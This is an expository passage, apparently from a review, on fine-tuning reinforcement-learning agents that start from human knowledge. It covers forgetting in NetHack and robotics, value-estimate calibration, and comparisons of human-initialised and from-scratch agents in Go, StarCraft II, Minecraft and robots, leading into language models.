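Wołczyk and colleagues give an example small enough to work through by hand. An agent on a line must walk right to fetch an apple, then left to carry it home. It gains a point for each step in the correct direction and loses one for each step in the other. Its only input, o, is −c on the way out and c on the way back. It moves right with probability σ(w·o + b), and training can change only w and b. The agent starts out trained only on the return trip.

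Suppose the earlier training began with w and b at 0 and stopped when the agent moved left 95 per cent of the time on the return trip. The agent then practises the outward trip until it moves right 95 per cent of the time there. If c is 1, this practice doesn't change its behaviour on the return trip. If c is 0.1, the practice reduces how often it moves left on the return trip from 95 per cent to about 6 per cent.

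The difference comes from how the two trips share the parameters. When c is 1, the inputs are far apart, and w can separate the trips. When c is 0.1, the inputs are almost the same, so training mostly changes b, which pushes the agent in the same direction on both trips. In experiments, Wołczyk and colleagues also found more forgetting when c was smaller. Forgetting also got worse when the apple was further away, because the agent was less likely to reach the return trip early in training.

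They describe two situations in which forgetting is likely. In a state coverage gap, the starting policy is good in the far states but has not learned the close ones. For example, a robot may know how to pick up an object but must now open a drawer to reach it. In an imperfect cloning gap, the starting policy is a slightly flawed copy of a good one. It behaves fairly well everywhere, but its small errors add up, so it seldom reaches the far states.

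The imperfect cloning gap seems to be the more common risk for human-initialised policies, because people's rules and demonstrations usually cover the whole task but contain some mistakes. The 90 per cent policy in the 20-step corridor has this gap. It reaches the last step in only about 1 in 7 episodes, so most of its experience comes from earlier steps.

### Penalties for leaving the starting policy

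Wołczyk and colleagues tested several ways to prevent forgetting. Three of them add a penalty to the training objective, so that the agent gains reward but pays for moving away from its starting policy, π*. Two of these penalties measure the change in behaviour with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(p ‖ q) = Σ_a p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) ),

which is 0 when two policies give every action the same probability. If the starting policy chooses between two actions with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the current policy chooses with 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is 0.37. If the current policy has reversed the original preference, it is 1.76.

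Kickstarting averages this divergence over the states that the agent currently visits:

L_KS = E over s from π_θ of D( π*(s) ‖ π_θ(s) ),

where π_θ is the current policy. Rehearsal, which Wołczyk and colleagues call behavioural cloning, uses the same formula but takes the states from a stored set, B:

L_BC = E over s from B of D( π*(s) ‖ π_θ(s) ).

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the parameters instead of changes in behaviour:

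L_EWC = Σ_i F_i (θ*_i − θ_i)².

Here θ*_i is the starting value of parameter i, θ_i is its current value, and F_i estimates how strongly the policy's action probabilities depend on it. The agent can freely change parameters that had little effect on the original behaviour.

Rehearsal can preserve a skill needed in places the agent has not reached yet, because the stored states can come from those places. Kickstarting can't do this, but it needs no stored data.

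A fourth method, episodic memory, keeps old experience in the memory the agent learns from, and uses no penalty. It suits only algorithms that can learn from another policy's experience, which excludes PPO.

### Hand-written rules in NetHack

NetHack is a text-based dungeon game with more than 50 levels, and it generates a new dungeon for every attempt. AutoAscend, the best NetHack bot at the time of the study, follows rules that people wrote from their knowledge of the game. Wołczyk and colleagues started from a neural network that another team had trained to copy AutoAscend's actions in 115 billion recorded steps. The network therefore acquired human knowledge indirectly, through AutoAscend, before reinforcement learning began.

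The table gives the average scores for one of the game's characters, the Human Monk.

| Agent | Protection against forgetting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | none | 776 |
| Copy of AutoAscend, before further training | not applicable | 5,218 |
| Copy, after plain fine-tuning | none | 647 |
| Copy, after fine-tuning | EWC | 3,976 |
| Copy, after fine-tuning | rehearsal of AutoAscend's games | 7,610 |
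| Copy, after fine-tuning | kickstarting | 10,588 |

Plain fine-tuning cut the starting policy's score by almost nine-tenths, leaving the agent slightly below one trained from scratch. When kickstarting kept the same policy close to its original behaviour, its score doubled. The starting policy was cloned from AutoAscend, which regularly left the dungeon's first level, but the copy rarely did, so this is an imperfect cloning gap.

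An untrained critic probably isn't the main cause of the loss. Copying actions doesn't teach an agent to predict reward, so Wołczyk and colleagues first trained the critic for 500 million steps while keeping the rest of the network fixed.

However, the runs also differed in whether they used the small bonus for varied behaviour that PPO often includes. The researchers switched it off when they used a method to prevent forgetting, but apparently left it on in plain fine-tuning, where it would have pushed the agent towards random actions. Its weight was small, but a run of plain fine-tuning without it would have shown how much it mattered.

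Kickstarting's penalty also shrank with every update, halving about every 35,000, while the rehearsal penalty stayed constant. This may partly explain why kickstarting did better. Wołczyk and colleagues warn that a penalty can prevent improvement when the starting policy is poor, because it preserves a person's mistakes along with their good advice.

Training can also erase some useful skills because they earn no immediate reward. One example is solving the box-pushing puzzles in a branch of NetHack, which unlocks valuable equipment. When the researchers placed agents at the start of a puzzle, the plain agent had lost the skill, and the kickstarted agent struggled to keep it because it rarely reached the puzzles in training. Rehearsal preserved the skill. In complete games, however, the rehearsing agent's average score on the puzzles was still zero, while the kickstarted agent, which got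 deeper into the dungeon, made a little progress on them.

### NetHack agents in 2025 and 2026

Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, later trained NetHack agents in which one part of the policy selects a longer-lasting behaviour and another carries it out. After 30 billion frames, these agents scored well above agents without this division. The score of 776 for training from scratch may therefore partly reflect the type of agent and the amount of training.

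Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026), in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, gave small language models a library of 78 hand-written skills, such as exploring a level or fighting a monster. The model chooses a skill, and ordinary code carries out the moves. The researchers trained each model with PPO from two starting points, the original model and a version first trained to imitate 1,024 games played by a larger language model.

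| Model | Copied the larger model first? | Score before PPO | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | no | 178 | 550 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | yes | 542 | 831 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | no | 216 | 675 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | yes | 626 | 1,016 |

Training preserved most of the benefit of copying. Copying gave Llama a lead of 364 points before PPO and 281 afterwards, and Qwen a lead of 410 before and 341 afterwards. The final scores are averages over three seeds after only 264 updates, so the lead might have shrunk further with more training.

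The agents may have kept their advantage partly because much of their ability was in the skill library. PPO could change which skill the model chose, but it couldn't change the code for exploring or fighting. Storing human knowledge outside the trainable parameters protects it from being overwritten, but also prevents training from correcting it.

These scores can't be compared directly with the Human Monk scores because the agents and training budgets differ too much. Cupiał and colleagues also report progression, a percentage that Epoch AI's *BALROG* page describes as based on the highest dungeon and experience levels reached. Their best trained agent achieved 5.25 per cent, and they write that their results "do not come close to solving NetHack".

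### Skills that the agent needs later

NetHack is the only one of Wołczyk and colleagues' three main tests whose starting policy came from human knowledge. The other two started from policies trained with reinforcement learning, but they make the forgetting easier to observe.

In the robot test, a simulated arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a peg out of a wall and push another object around a wall. The starting policy could already do the last two stages every time but had not learned the first two. Plain fine-tuning produced almost the same results as training from scratch, while an agent fine-tuned with rehearsal completed all four stages in 80 per cent of attempts. The researchers used at least 20 seeds, far more than is usual in this area.

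They also tracked how probable the starting policy's actions in the last stage remained as training changed the policy. After 100,000 steps, the agent still gave some of the original actions a high probability, but its success rate had dropped to zero. After 500,000 steps, all the original actions had become improbable. When the agent eventually learned the stage again, the probabilities didn't return to their original values, so it had found a different solution.

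Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player explores a maze of rooms, gave a similar result. The starting policy had practised only from the seventh room onwards. Under plain fine-tuning, its success in that room fell while it was learning the earlier ones. Its success there improved once the agent reached the room again, after about 20 million steps, but never fully recovered. Some of the initial training carried over, since the agent left the unfamiliar first room sooner than one trained from scratch.

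Kickstarting failed completely in both tests because it held the agent to the starting policy in the close states, where that policy had not learned how to act. If a person's advice covers only the end of a task, the kickstarting penalty would need to apply only there.

### Damaged advice in the key-and-box task

Kadkol and Wong observed a similar collapse with rules that a language model had written. Their agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network to make its estimates. In some tests they replaced one of the eight sub-skills in the key-and-box rules with random actions, and in others they replaced two at once.

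The direct warm start trained the network on successful episodes generated with the damaged rules, so the agent began by copying their actions. Performance collapsed to near zero between 500,000 and 1 million steps. By 2 million steps, agents with one damaged sub-skill had recovered to about 0.4–0.7, but the agent with both the key pick-up and the search for the box damaged had reached only about 0.2.

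The mistakes in the rules can't fully explain the collapse. Rules with a random key pick-up still did well on their own, yet the agent that copied them also collapsed, though later than most of the others, so training had erased behaviour that worked. Kadkol and Wong argue that the updates overwrote the copied behaviour before the agent had learned to make up for the damaged sub-skill.

The value warm start gives the agent no actions to copy. Kadkol and Wong first trained a network to imitate the damaged rules, using only what the agent itself can see. They then ran this imitator, recorded how much reward followed each observation o, and fitted an estimate V(o). Finally, they set

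Q(o, a) = V(o) for every action a.

The agent initially has no preference between actions, so it scores near zero. Once an action leads to a promising observation, the agent's estimate for that action rises. In most cases with one damaged sub-skill, the agent reached a score of about 0.9 within 500,000 steps and did not collapse. The slowest case with two damaged sub-skills levelled off at around 0.6.

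This result suggests that knowledge of which situations are promising can outlast knowledge of which actions to take. However, the two warm starts also differed in other ways. The value method learned from failed episodes, which the direct method discarded. It also used the total reward from complete episodes, which gives a clearer signal when the only reward comes at the end.

Both types of agent kept consulting the rules during training, so measuring the warm start's contribution would have required a comparison with an agent that had a random start and the same continuing advice. If training lasted 2 million steps, the agents' reliance on the rules reached its minimum at about 400,000 steps, shortly before the collapse. Losing this support may have contributed to the collapse, although the value method used the same schedule and did not collapse.

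The results are averages over five seeds on one small task. Kadkol and Wong describe the advice as requiring effectively no human effort, but this doesn't count the time they spent correcting the prompts by hand.

### Mismatched value estimates

An agent can also lose a good policy because its estimates of future reward are wrong. Researchers have studied this most closely in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy and value estimates from recorded data before it practises. Many offline methods give low estimates to actions that are rare in the data, since the agent can't test them.

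*Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) showed how this caution can backfire. Suppose the starting policy's action is really worth 10 points, but the agent estimates it at only 2. If the agent tries a clumsy alternative and finds that it is worth 4, the alternative looks better and training moves the policy towards it. The agent returns to the good action only when its estimate for that action has risen to a realistic level. In experiments with a simulated robot, the policy recovered while these estimates were being corrected.

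Their solution is to keep the estimates calibrated. For each state s in the data, the estimated value of the learned policy π must be at least the true value of a weaker reference policy μ:

E over a from π of Q(s, a) ≥ V^μ(s).

The reference is usually the policy that produced the data. If that policy is worth 6 points in the example, the method stops pushing the estimate down once it reaches 6, and the clumsy action no longer looks attractive. An action worth 7 would still look attractive, so calibration limits the problem without removing it. The method replaces Q(s, a) with max(Q(s, a), V^μ(s)) in the term that lowers the estimates, which takes one line of code. The method beat earlier ones on 9 of 11 tasks.

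Cal-QL continues to train on the recorded data during practice. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) found that Cal-QL and two other leading methods performed poorly without these data. In a simulated kitchen, the success rates of the other two methods fell to nearly zero and did not recover, while Cal-QL's recovered but barely improved on its starting level.

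Zhou and colleagues trace the failure to what they call a downward spiral. An agent updates its estimate of an action's value using the reward plus its estimate for the next situation. If the next situation is worth 10 but wasn't in the data, the agent may estimate it at 2. The update then lowers the estimate for the action that led there. Later updates pass the error back to earlier actions, and the policy changes before the estimates recover.

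They call a drop "unlearning" if the agent may recover from it, and "forgetting" if the damage makes recovery nearly impossible. By these definitions, Kadkol and Wong's direct agents unlearned their advice, while the plain NetHack agent forgot what it had copied.

Their remedy, Warm Start Reinforcement Learning (WSRL), runs the starting policy unchanged for 5,000 steps before any updates. The agent then trains on this new experience with a standard algorithm that doesn't deliberately lower the estimates. Performance still dips at first but recovers quickly. Without the initial 5,000 steps, performance was much worse or more erratic in the three environments they tested.

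They also tested which part of the starting point helped. Starting with the learned policy was crucial for fast progress in the kitchen tasks. The learned value estimates helped in mazes, where the data covered many situations, but made little difference in some other tasks.

On a real robot arm, WSRL raised a policy's success rate at fitting a pegged block into its holes from 13 in 20 attempts to 20 in 20. This took 18 minutes, including 11 for the initial 5,000 steps. A rival method that started from a random policy, with the same data in its memory, had no successes after 50 minutes. The data came from an earlier training run, not from a person, so the result supports warm starts in general.

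Human-written policies are especially vulnerable to critic errors when they come without value estimates, as Silva and Gombolay's trees did. Suppose a taxi earns 8 points a trip and its critic predicts 20. Every action, even a good one, then looks worse than expected, so PPO lowers its probability. These errors largely average out over enough episodes, but a few early updates may still damage the person's rules. Training the critic before changing the policy, as Wołczyk and colleagues did, is a simple precaution.

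### A tie after the start is lost

In NetHack, plain fine-tuning erased the valuable knowledge that the warm-started policy had from AutoAscend. Its score fell from 5,218 to 647, close to the 776 reached by training from scratch. The same starting policy reached 10,588 with kickstarting, so the similar final scores don't mean that the knowledge was worthless.

Whether a human start appears to help depends partly on the training method. Zhou and colleagues found that agents pre-trained with earlier offline methods often learned more slowly than an agent that began with a random policy and kept the recorded data in its memory. After they changed how practice began, the pre-trained agent learned faster.

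Forgetting might also explain why LOKI did badly in Silva and Gombolay's wildfire study after copying the best participant's rules. If its score was high when it switched from imitation to reinforcement learning and fell soon afterwards, it had learned the rules and then lost them, but if its score was already low at the switch, the imitation had failed.

The published scores for Tambwekar and colleagues' agents show no such collapse, since the language tree's small lead over the random tree hardly changed during training. But an average score can't show whether the final policy still follows the person's description. Comparing the trained tree's actions with the original tree's, as Wołczyk and colleagues did for the robot, would show how much of it remains.

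## Do human demonstrations give the same advantage in games and robotics?

Laboratories have trained agents on much harder tasks than driving a taxi or following a wildfire, sometimes for weeks on hundreds of processors. Some of these agents began by copying recordings of people, and others began at random. In Go, the agent that began at random became the stronger one. In StarCraft II, an agent without human data rated below the game's easiest built-in opponent. How much human data helps seems to depend largely on what an agent can use in its place.

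Most of the game results date from 2016 to 2023, so they are not a guide to what current agents can do, but they remain some of the largest experiments on the question.

### Go

AlphaGo, a program DeepMind built in 2015, began its training on human games. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a network to predict the next move in 160,000 games that strong players had played on an online server. Training took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors, after which the network picked the human player's move 57 per cent of the time.

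They then used this network as the starting policy for reinforcement learning. The policy played 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After a day, it won more than 80 per cent of its games against the starting policy.

AlphaGo also searched through possible continuations, using a policy to choose which moves to examine. The search worked better with the original policy, which copied human play, than with the version improved by reinforcement learning, even though the original was the weaker player. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people choose a varied range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

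AlphaGo Zero started from completely random play (DeepMind, 2017). In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced the human games with a cycle of search and self-play, in which the program plays against itself. In each position, the program simulates 1,600 continuations. The network's move probabilities, p, guide this search, but moves that turn out well receive more of the simulations. Each move's share of the simulations becomes its new probability, π. For example, a move with p = 0.1 that the search tries in 800 of the 1,600 simulations gets π = 0.5.

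At the end of the game, the result z is 1 or −1. Training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ_a π_a log p_a,

where v is the network's prediction of the result. (A further term keeps the network's weights small.) The network therefore learns to predict both the winner and the outcome of the search. A better network then improves the search, which provides better targets for the next round.

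The reward comes only at the end of a game, as in the 20-step corridor where a random agent needed a million episodes. Self-play still provides wins to learn from, because one side wins every game even when both play randomly. The opponent also improves at the same pace as the agent, unlike the fixed opponents in Silva and Gombolay's StarCraft games.

AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, after 36 hours of training. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. That score can't isolate the effect of human data because the programs also had different networks, inputs and search methods. Two changes to the network each added about 600 Elo points, and a lead of 200 points means winning about 75 per cent of games.

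Silver and colleagues ran a more careful test by training a second network of the same design to predict human moves. It played better at first, but the self-play agent overtook it within 24 hours. The second network never received any reinforcement learning, so the test compares imitating people with learning from scratch through self-play. It doesn't show how strong the second network would have become if it had also trained through self-play.

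AlphaGo Master comes closest to providing that comparison because it used the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but was first trained on human games.

| Program | Start | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | human games | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | human games | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | human games | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | random | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero also beat Master by 89 games to 11. But Master kept some hand-designed inputs and an older way of evaluating positions, and Silver and colleagues give no training time in their description of Master. Any of these differences could explain the gap. The result shows that the highest level of play didn't require a human start, but it is much weaker evidence for their suggestion that human data may set an upper limit on performance.

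They also write that learning without human data took just a few more hours than learning from it. This is true of elapsed time, but learning without human data took far more computation. Each search took about 0.4 seconds and a game of Go lasts roughly 150 moves, so the 4.9 million games in the three-day run required around nine years of searching, spread over many machines. The human-trained network learned from games that people had already played.

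### StarCraft II

Self-play alone was not enough in StarCraft II. AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 agent, rated above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players, and it relied on human data throughout its training. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained it to copy 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 per cent. Imitation alone made it better than 84 per cent of human players.

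During reinforcement learning, the agent was penalised for moving away from the copied policy, much as in kickstarting. It also received a summary of the strategy from a recorded human game, such as the order in which the player constructed buildings, and was sometimes rewarded for following it.

To measure how much each use of human data helped, they trained simpler versions of the agent on one map with one race.

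| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None, reinforcement learning only | 149 |
| Copying human games, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Copying, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for leaving the copied policy | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies to follow | 1,540 |

On this scale, a player that never acts is rated 0, the game's "very easy" opponent is rated 418, and its "elite" opponent is rated 603. The agent without human data was therefore some way below the very easy opponent. This fits Silva and Gombolay's finding that agents without human rules never beat that opponent, even though AlphaStar was a far stronger learning system than theirs.

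The starting policy accounts for most of the difference, since it raised the result of reinforcement learning from 149 to 1,020. But without the penalty for moving away from the copied policy, practice improved that policy by only 84 points. The penalty added another 380 points, probably in part because it limited forgetting. An experiment that used the human games only as a starting point would have underestimated what they could contribute.

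This is one of the fairest comparisons available, because every version that used reinforcement learning had the same limit of 10 billion steps, although the human-started versions also had extra training to copy human play. The limit was low compared with the full AlphaStar system, in which each agent's learner processed about 50,000 steps a second for 44 days, or about 190 billion steps. An agent without human data might have improved a great deal with that much practice, though it would have needed a large improvement to catch up.

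Self-play worked much better in Go than in StarCraft. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a StarCraft agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it starts to build aircraft, it will use them badly and lose more often, so training steers it back to ground units. It would have to carry out a precise sequence over thousands of steps before the new strategy worked. The agent wins plenty of games in self-play, but those wins may only refine the strategy it already has. Self-play can also cycle, with each new strategy beating the last one but losing to an earlier one.

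AlphaStar also lacked AlphaGo Zero's search. A Go program has the whole position and the exact rules, so it can compute the result of any sequence of moves. A StarCraft player can't see everything the opponent is doing and has about 10^26 possible actions at each step, compared with about 250 moves in Go. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, so it is unclear how much search alone would have helped.

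Results in Dota 2, another fast team game, suggest that people can supply the missing knowledge through the reward instead of through demonstrations. OpenAI Five learned the game by self-play, without copying human games, and beat a professional team. Vinyals and colleagues point out that it used hand-designed rewards, simplified rules and fixed programs for parts of the game.

### Minecraft

In Minecraft, players gather materials and craft them into tools, which let them gather better materials. A diamond pickaxe comes near the end of this chain, and a proficient player usually needs more than 20 minutes to make one. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) gave agents 10 minutes to make one with the same mouse and keyboard controls a person uses.

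Many people post videos of themselves playing Minecraft, but the videos don't record which keys they pressed. Baker and colleagues paid people to play, recorded their actions, and trained a model on 1,962 hours of these recordings to infer the actions from the video. The model identified 90.6 per cent of key presses correctly. Its input included video from after each action as well as before, which made inferring the action much easier than deciding what to do next. The researchers then used the model to label 70,000 hours of online video and trained a policy to copy the labelled actions.

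In the reinforcement learning stage, the agents earned a reward for each item on the way to the pickaxe. The results depended heavily on the starting policy.

| Starting policy | Result of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Random | almost no reward; never reliably collected logs |
| Copy of the online videos | reward of about 13; mined iron ore and made furnaces |
| The same, then trained further on videos of early play | reward of 25; diamonds in almost 20% of episodes, diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |

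Human players with the same goal collected diamonds in 15 per cent of episodes and made the pickaxe in 12 per cent. The best agent was therefore about as good as people at finding diamonds but worse at making the pickaxe.

The random agent failed at the start of the chain. To collect one log, a player facing a tree has to hold the attack button for 60 consecutive frames. An agent that pressed it at random half the time would have a (1/2)^60 chance of success on a given attempt, which is less than one in a billion billion. An agent that never gets a log can't reach the later items, so the rewards for those items can't help it learn.

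The agent in the middle row learned to make a furnace but never to smelt iron in it. Baker and colleagues think the copied policy was too unlikely to try smelting, even when it had the materials. Copying more early-game videos solved the problem. The advantage also depended on a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Without it, the best agent stopped improving after about 100,000 episodes and got no further than crafting tables.

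The randomly initialised agent had the same reward and learning algorithm, so the comparison is a good test of how much the starting policy matters. The total amount of training was less equal, because training the larger version of the copied policy took nine days on 720 graphics processors, in addition to the 1.3 million episodes of practice.

A year later, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) seemed to contradict the result. It reports that DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, with no human demonstrations. DreamerV3 learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, and improves its policy by practising on those predictions. It can therefore learn far more from each hour in the real game.

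However, DreamerV3 played with simpler controls. It could craft an item with a single action instead of dragging materials around a menu, and blocks broke much faster, so it didn't have to hold a button down as long. Both changes removed obstacles that had stopped Baker and colleagues' random agent. Its goal was also easier, since a player has to find diamonds before making a pickaxe from them.

The two results are compatible. A good learning algorithm can find diamonds without demonstrations once people have simplified the controls, while a more ordinary algorithm with the full controls couldn't collect a log. Running DreamerV3 with a mouse and keyboard would help show how much of its success came from the world model.

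*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes DreamerV3's successor, Dreamer 4, which obtained diamonds without practising in the game at all. It learned a world model from videos of recorded play, only a small share of which needed to include the player's actions, and then practised inside that model. Because its knowledge of the game came from recordings, its use of data is closer to Video PreTraining's than to DreamerV3's. The world model is still far from a full copy of the game, with a short memory and imprecise predictions of what the player is carrying.

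### Montezuma's Revenge

In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) trained an agent to play the Atari game, which has a maze of rooms, using one recording of a person playing. The agent started each training episode at a saved point in the recording, at first near the end and then gradually earlier, rather than copying the person's actions.

Training therefore works backwards through the task, as it does with Uchendu and colleagues' guide, but the agent always begins where it needs to practise. In the 20-step corridor, it takes two attempts on average to guess each new step correctly. The attempts get longer as the starting point moves back, so the total is 2 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 420 steps. In a 40-step corridor, the total rises to 1,640, about four times as many, while a random agent would need about a million times as many episodes as in the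 20-step corridor. Salimans and Chen show the same change from exponential to quadratic growth in a toy task. In the real game, their agent scored 74,500, higher than any previously published result.

*Go-Explore* (2019) describes a system that uses no human demonstrations. It saves the state of the game whenever it reaches a situation it hasn't seen before. It then returns to one of these saved states, explores at random from there, and saves any new situations it finds. This lets it build on earlier progress without having to repeat the whole route through random actions. This version decides whether a situation is new by comparing shrunken images of the screen, which requires no specific knowledge of the game.

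The exploration stage reached an average score of 57,439 in a version of the game where the same actions always had the same results, so the system then had to train a policy that could cope with variation. It used an adapted form of Salimans and Chen's method, replacing the human recording with several of its own best runs. The human demonstration and the automatic search therefore both provided a route for the agent to learn from.

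The two scores aren't directly comparable, because one is a trained agent's high score and the other is an average from the exploration stage. The projects also used different training budgets. But exploration could almost certainly replace the demonstration in this game, because the later *First return, then explore* (2020) reports scores well above the human world record of 1.2 million.

In 51 of the 57 runs that solved the first level, the highest-scoring route the search found exploited a bug in the treasure room. A search for points does not favour the intended way of playing, but a person's demonstration can steer an agent towards it.

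Both methods depend on returning to saved states, which is easy in an emulator. The 2020 work also tested a version that does not need saved states but must train a policy to return to promising places. This version ran on 16 machines, each with a graphics processor.

### Robots

A physical robot has few of these substitutes. Nobody can restore a saved state after the robot drops a cup, and no set of rules predicts exactly how a cable will bend. The robot also has to practise in real time. Baker and colleagues' agents learned from about 14 billion frames at 20 frames a second, which would take one robot 22 years. A hundred robots would need almost three months, and people would have to put objects back and repair whatever the random movements broke.

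Learning from scratch on hardware can still be practical when the reward gives constant feedback. In 2022, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine had a four-legged robot learn to walk in about 20 minutes without demonstrations or a simulator. A walking robot can get a reward for its speed at every time step, whereas a robot fitting a plug into a socket may get none until the plug goes in.

In 2017, Rajeswaran and colleagues introduced DAPG, an early test of demonstrations for manipulation. They trained a simulated hand to open a door, hammer a nail, move a ball and turn a pen. For each task, the policy first copied 25 human demonstrations and then improved through reinforcement learning, which took the equivalent of roughly 3 to 6 hours on a robot. Agents that started from scratch with carefully designed rewards also learned the tasks, but needed roughly 16 to 98 hours. With a simpler reward for success,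 they learned only to turn the pen. Demonstrations therefore reduced both the training time and the need for carefully designed rewards.

One of the strongest results on real robots comes from HIL-SERL, a method Luo and colleagues released in 2024 and published in a journal in 2025. A person records 20 to 30 demonstrations, then watches the robot practise and takes over the controls when it goes wrong. Within 1 to 2.5 hours, the robots succeeded almost every time at tasks such as installing computer memory. Robots that only imitated people succeeded about half as often on average. Agents that Luo and colleagues trained without demonstrations or corrections never succeeded.

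HIL-SERL keeps the demonstrations in the agent's memory and learns from them during practice, but its policy starts out random, so it is evidence for the value of human data more than for the value of a human-initialised policy. Zhou and colleagues' test on a robot arm suggests that the starting policy can matter too, since their pre-trained agent succeeded where an agent that started with a random policy and the same data failed. However, those data did not come from a person.

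The largest robot systems start from a policy trained to copy human demonstrations. In November 2025, the company Physical Intelligence described π*0.6, a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs the robot's movements. The model learned from demonstrations, then from its own attempts and people's corrections. On some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso, learning from experience more than doubled the number of tasks it completed per hour and cut failures by about half. The company compared the model with earlier versions and other training methods but didn't train an agent from scratch, so the results don't show how much the demonstrations helped.

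SimpleVLA-RL, another 2025 project, provides some evidence on that point in simulation. After a model had copied one demonstration of each task, reinforcement learning raised its success rate on a set of long tasks from about 17 to 92 per cent. In a separate test, a model that had seen no demonstrations of the tasks began with no successes and still had none after reinforcement learning. That model had already learned from other robot data, so general experience with robots doesn't guarantee enough coverage of a new task.

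### When can an agent from scratch catch up?

The table sets out the main comparisons.

| Task | Agent without demonstrations | What it used instead | Same amount of practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | became stronger | self-play and search with exact rules | no |
| StarCraft II | stayed far behind | self-play | yes |
| Minecraft, full controls | learned almost nothing | rewards for each item | yes |
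| Minecraft, simpler controls | found diamonds | a learned world model | no |
| Montezuma's Revenge | passed the demonstration-based score | returns to saved states | no |
| Simulated hand | caught up | carefully designed rewards | no, 3 to 29 times as much |

The agents without demonstrations did well when they had another way to get useful feedback early. In Go, every game produced a winner, and search could improve on the network's choice in each position. In Montezuma's Revenge, the system could keep any progress it made by chance. With the simulated hand, the designed rewards gave the agent credit for getting closer to the goal. In StarCraft II, the agent got feedback, but this led it to refine what it already did. In Minecraft with full controls, the agent got almost no feedback at the start.

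The last column weakens the successes from scratch as evidence against human data. In StarCraft II and in Minecraft with full controls, where both agents had the same amount of practice, the human-started agent did much better. The agents from scratch did better only in comparisons where the amount of practice, the algorithm or the task also differed. These successes show that a task can be learned without demonstrations, but they don't show that demonstrations would have been useless to the same agent. Testing this in Go would require training AlphaGo Zero twice, once from random play and once from human games, with everything else equal.

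The substitutes also take time and effort. Self-play took millions of games, and the simulated hand needed up to 98 hours of practice instead of 6. People also have to write an exact simulator, simplify the controls or design a reward. Where a fast simulator already exists, letting the agent explore may take less effort than collecting demonstrations. A physical robot has to practise in real time, and a person can often record 25 demonstrations in less than an hour.

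An agent trained by self-play may also catch up on score but still play poorly with people. Self-play teaches it to do well against copies of itself, which suits Go, but in a game such as Diplomacy it has to cooperate with people who may play quite differently.

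## What do language models show, given that they start from human text?

Language models learn from far more human behaviour than any of the agents in games or robotics. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text written mostly by people. If the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, pretraining is behaviour cloning. The resulting policy continues a text roughly as a person might, so a pretrained model is an extreme case of a human-initialised policy.

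The language model DeepSeek-V3-Base learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), these included a lot of mathematics and code, so the model had already seen many worked solutions before reinforcement learning began. Some of the pages contained answers from OpenAI's models, so people didn't write all the demonstrations.

### The missing baseline

Reinforcement learning can improve a pretrained model on tasks where a program checks the result. The model earns 1 point if its final answer to a maths problem is correct or its code passes every test, and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

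A model trained from scratch this way would almost never earn a point. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible 20-token answers, and useful solutions are usually much longer. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that random sampling would eventually produce a correct solution, but not within any realistic budget.

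The reward also carries very little information. DeepSeek trained one of its models on about 5.3 million answers, and marking an answer right or wrong provides at most one bit. A randomly initialised network probably could not learn English, Chinese and algebra from so few bits.

Language models start from human text, so experiments with them compare weaker and stronger human initialisations. These experiments can show whether extra guidance helps such a model, but they can't measure the value of the text itself.

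DeepSeek's experiments suggest that what a model has learned before reinforcement learning matters as well as its size. Its researchers first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Neither improved meaningfully on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, while larger models did. But Qwen2-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, reached 22.3 per cent on the 2024 exam after about 10,000 updates. A version trained to follow instructions scored 7.9 per cent.

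### Training with and without curated examples

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base. The researchers skipped the usual stage of training the model to copy curated solutions because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit exploration. The "zero" refers only to the absence of these curated solutions, although the researchers sometimes describe the method as reinforcement learning from scratch.

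Their algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), is a variant of PPO that needs no critic. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward r_i with the rewards of the whole group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r).

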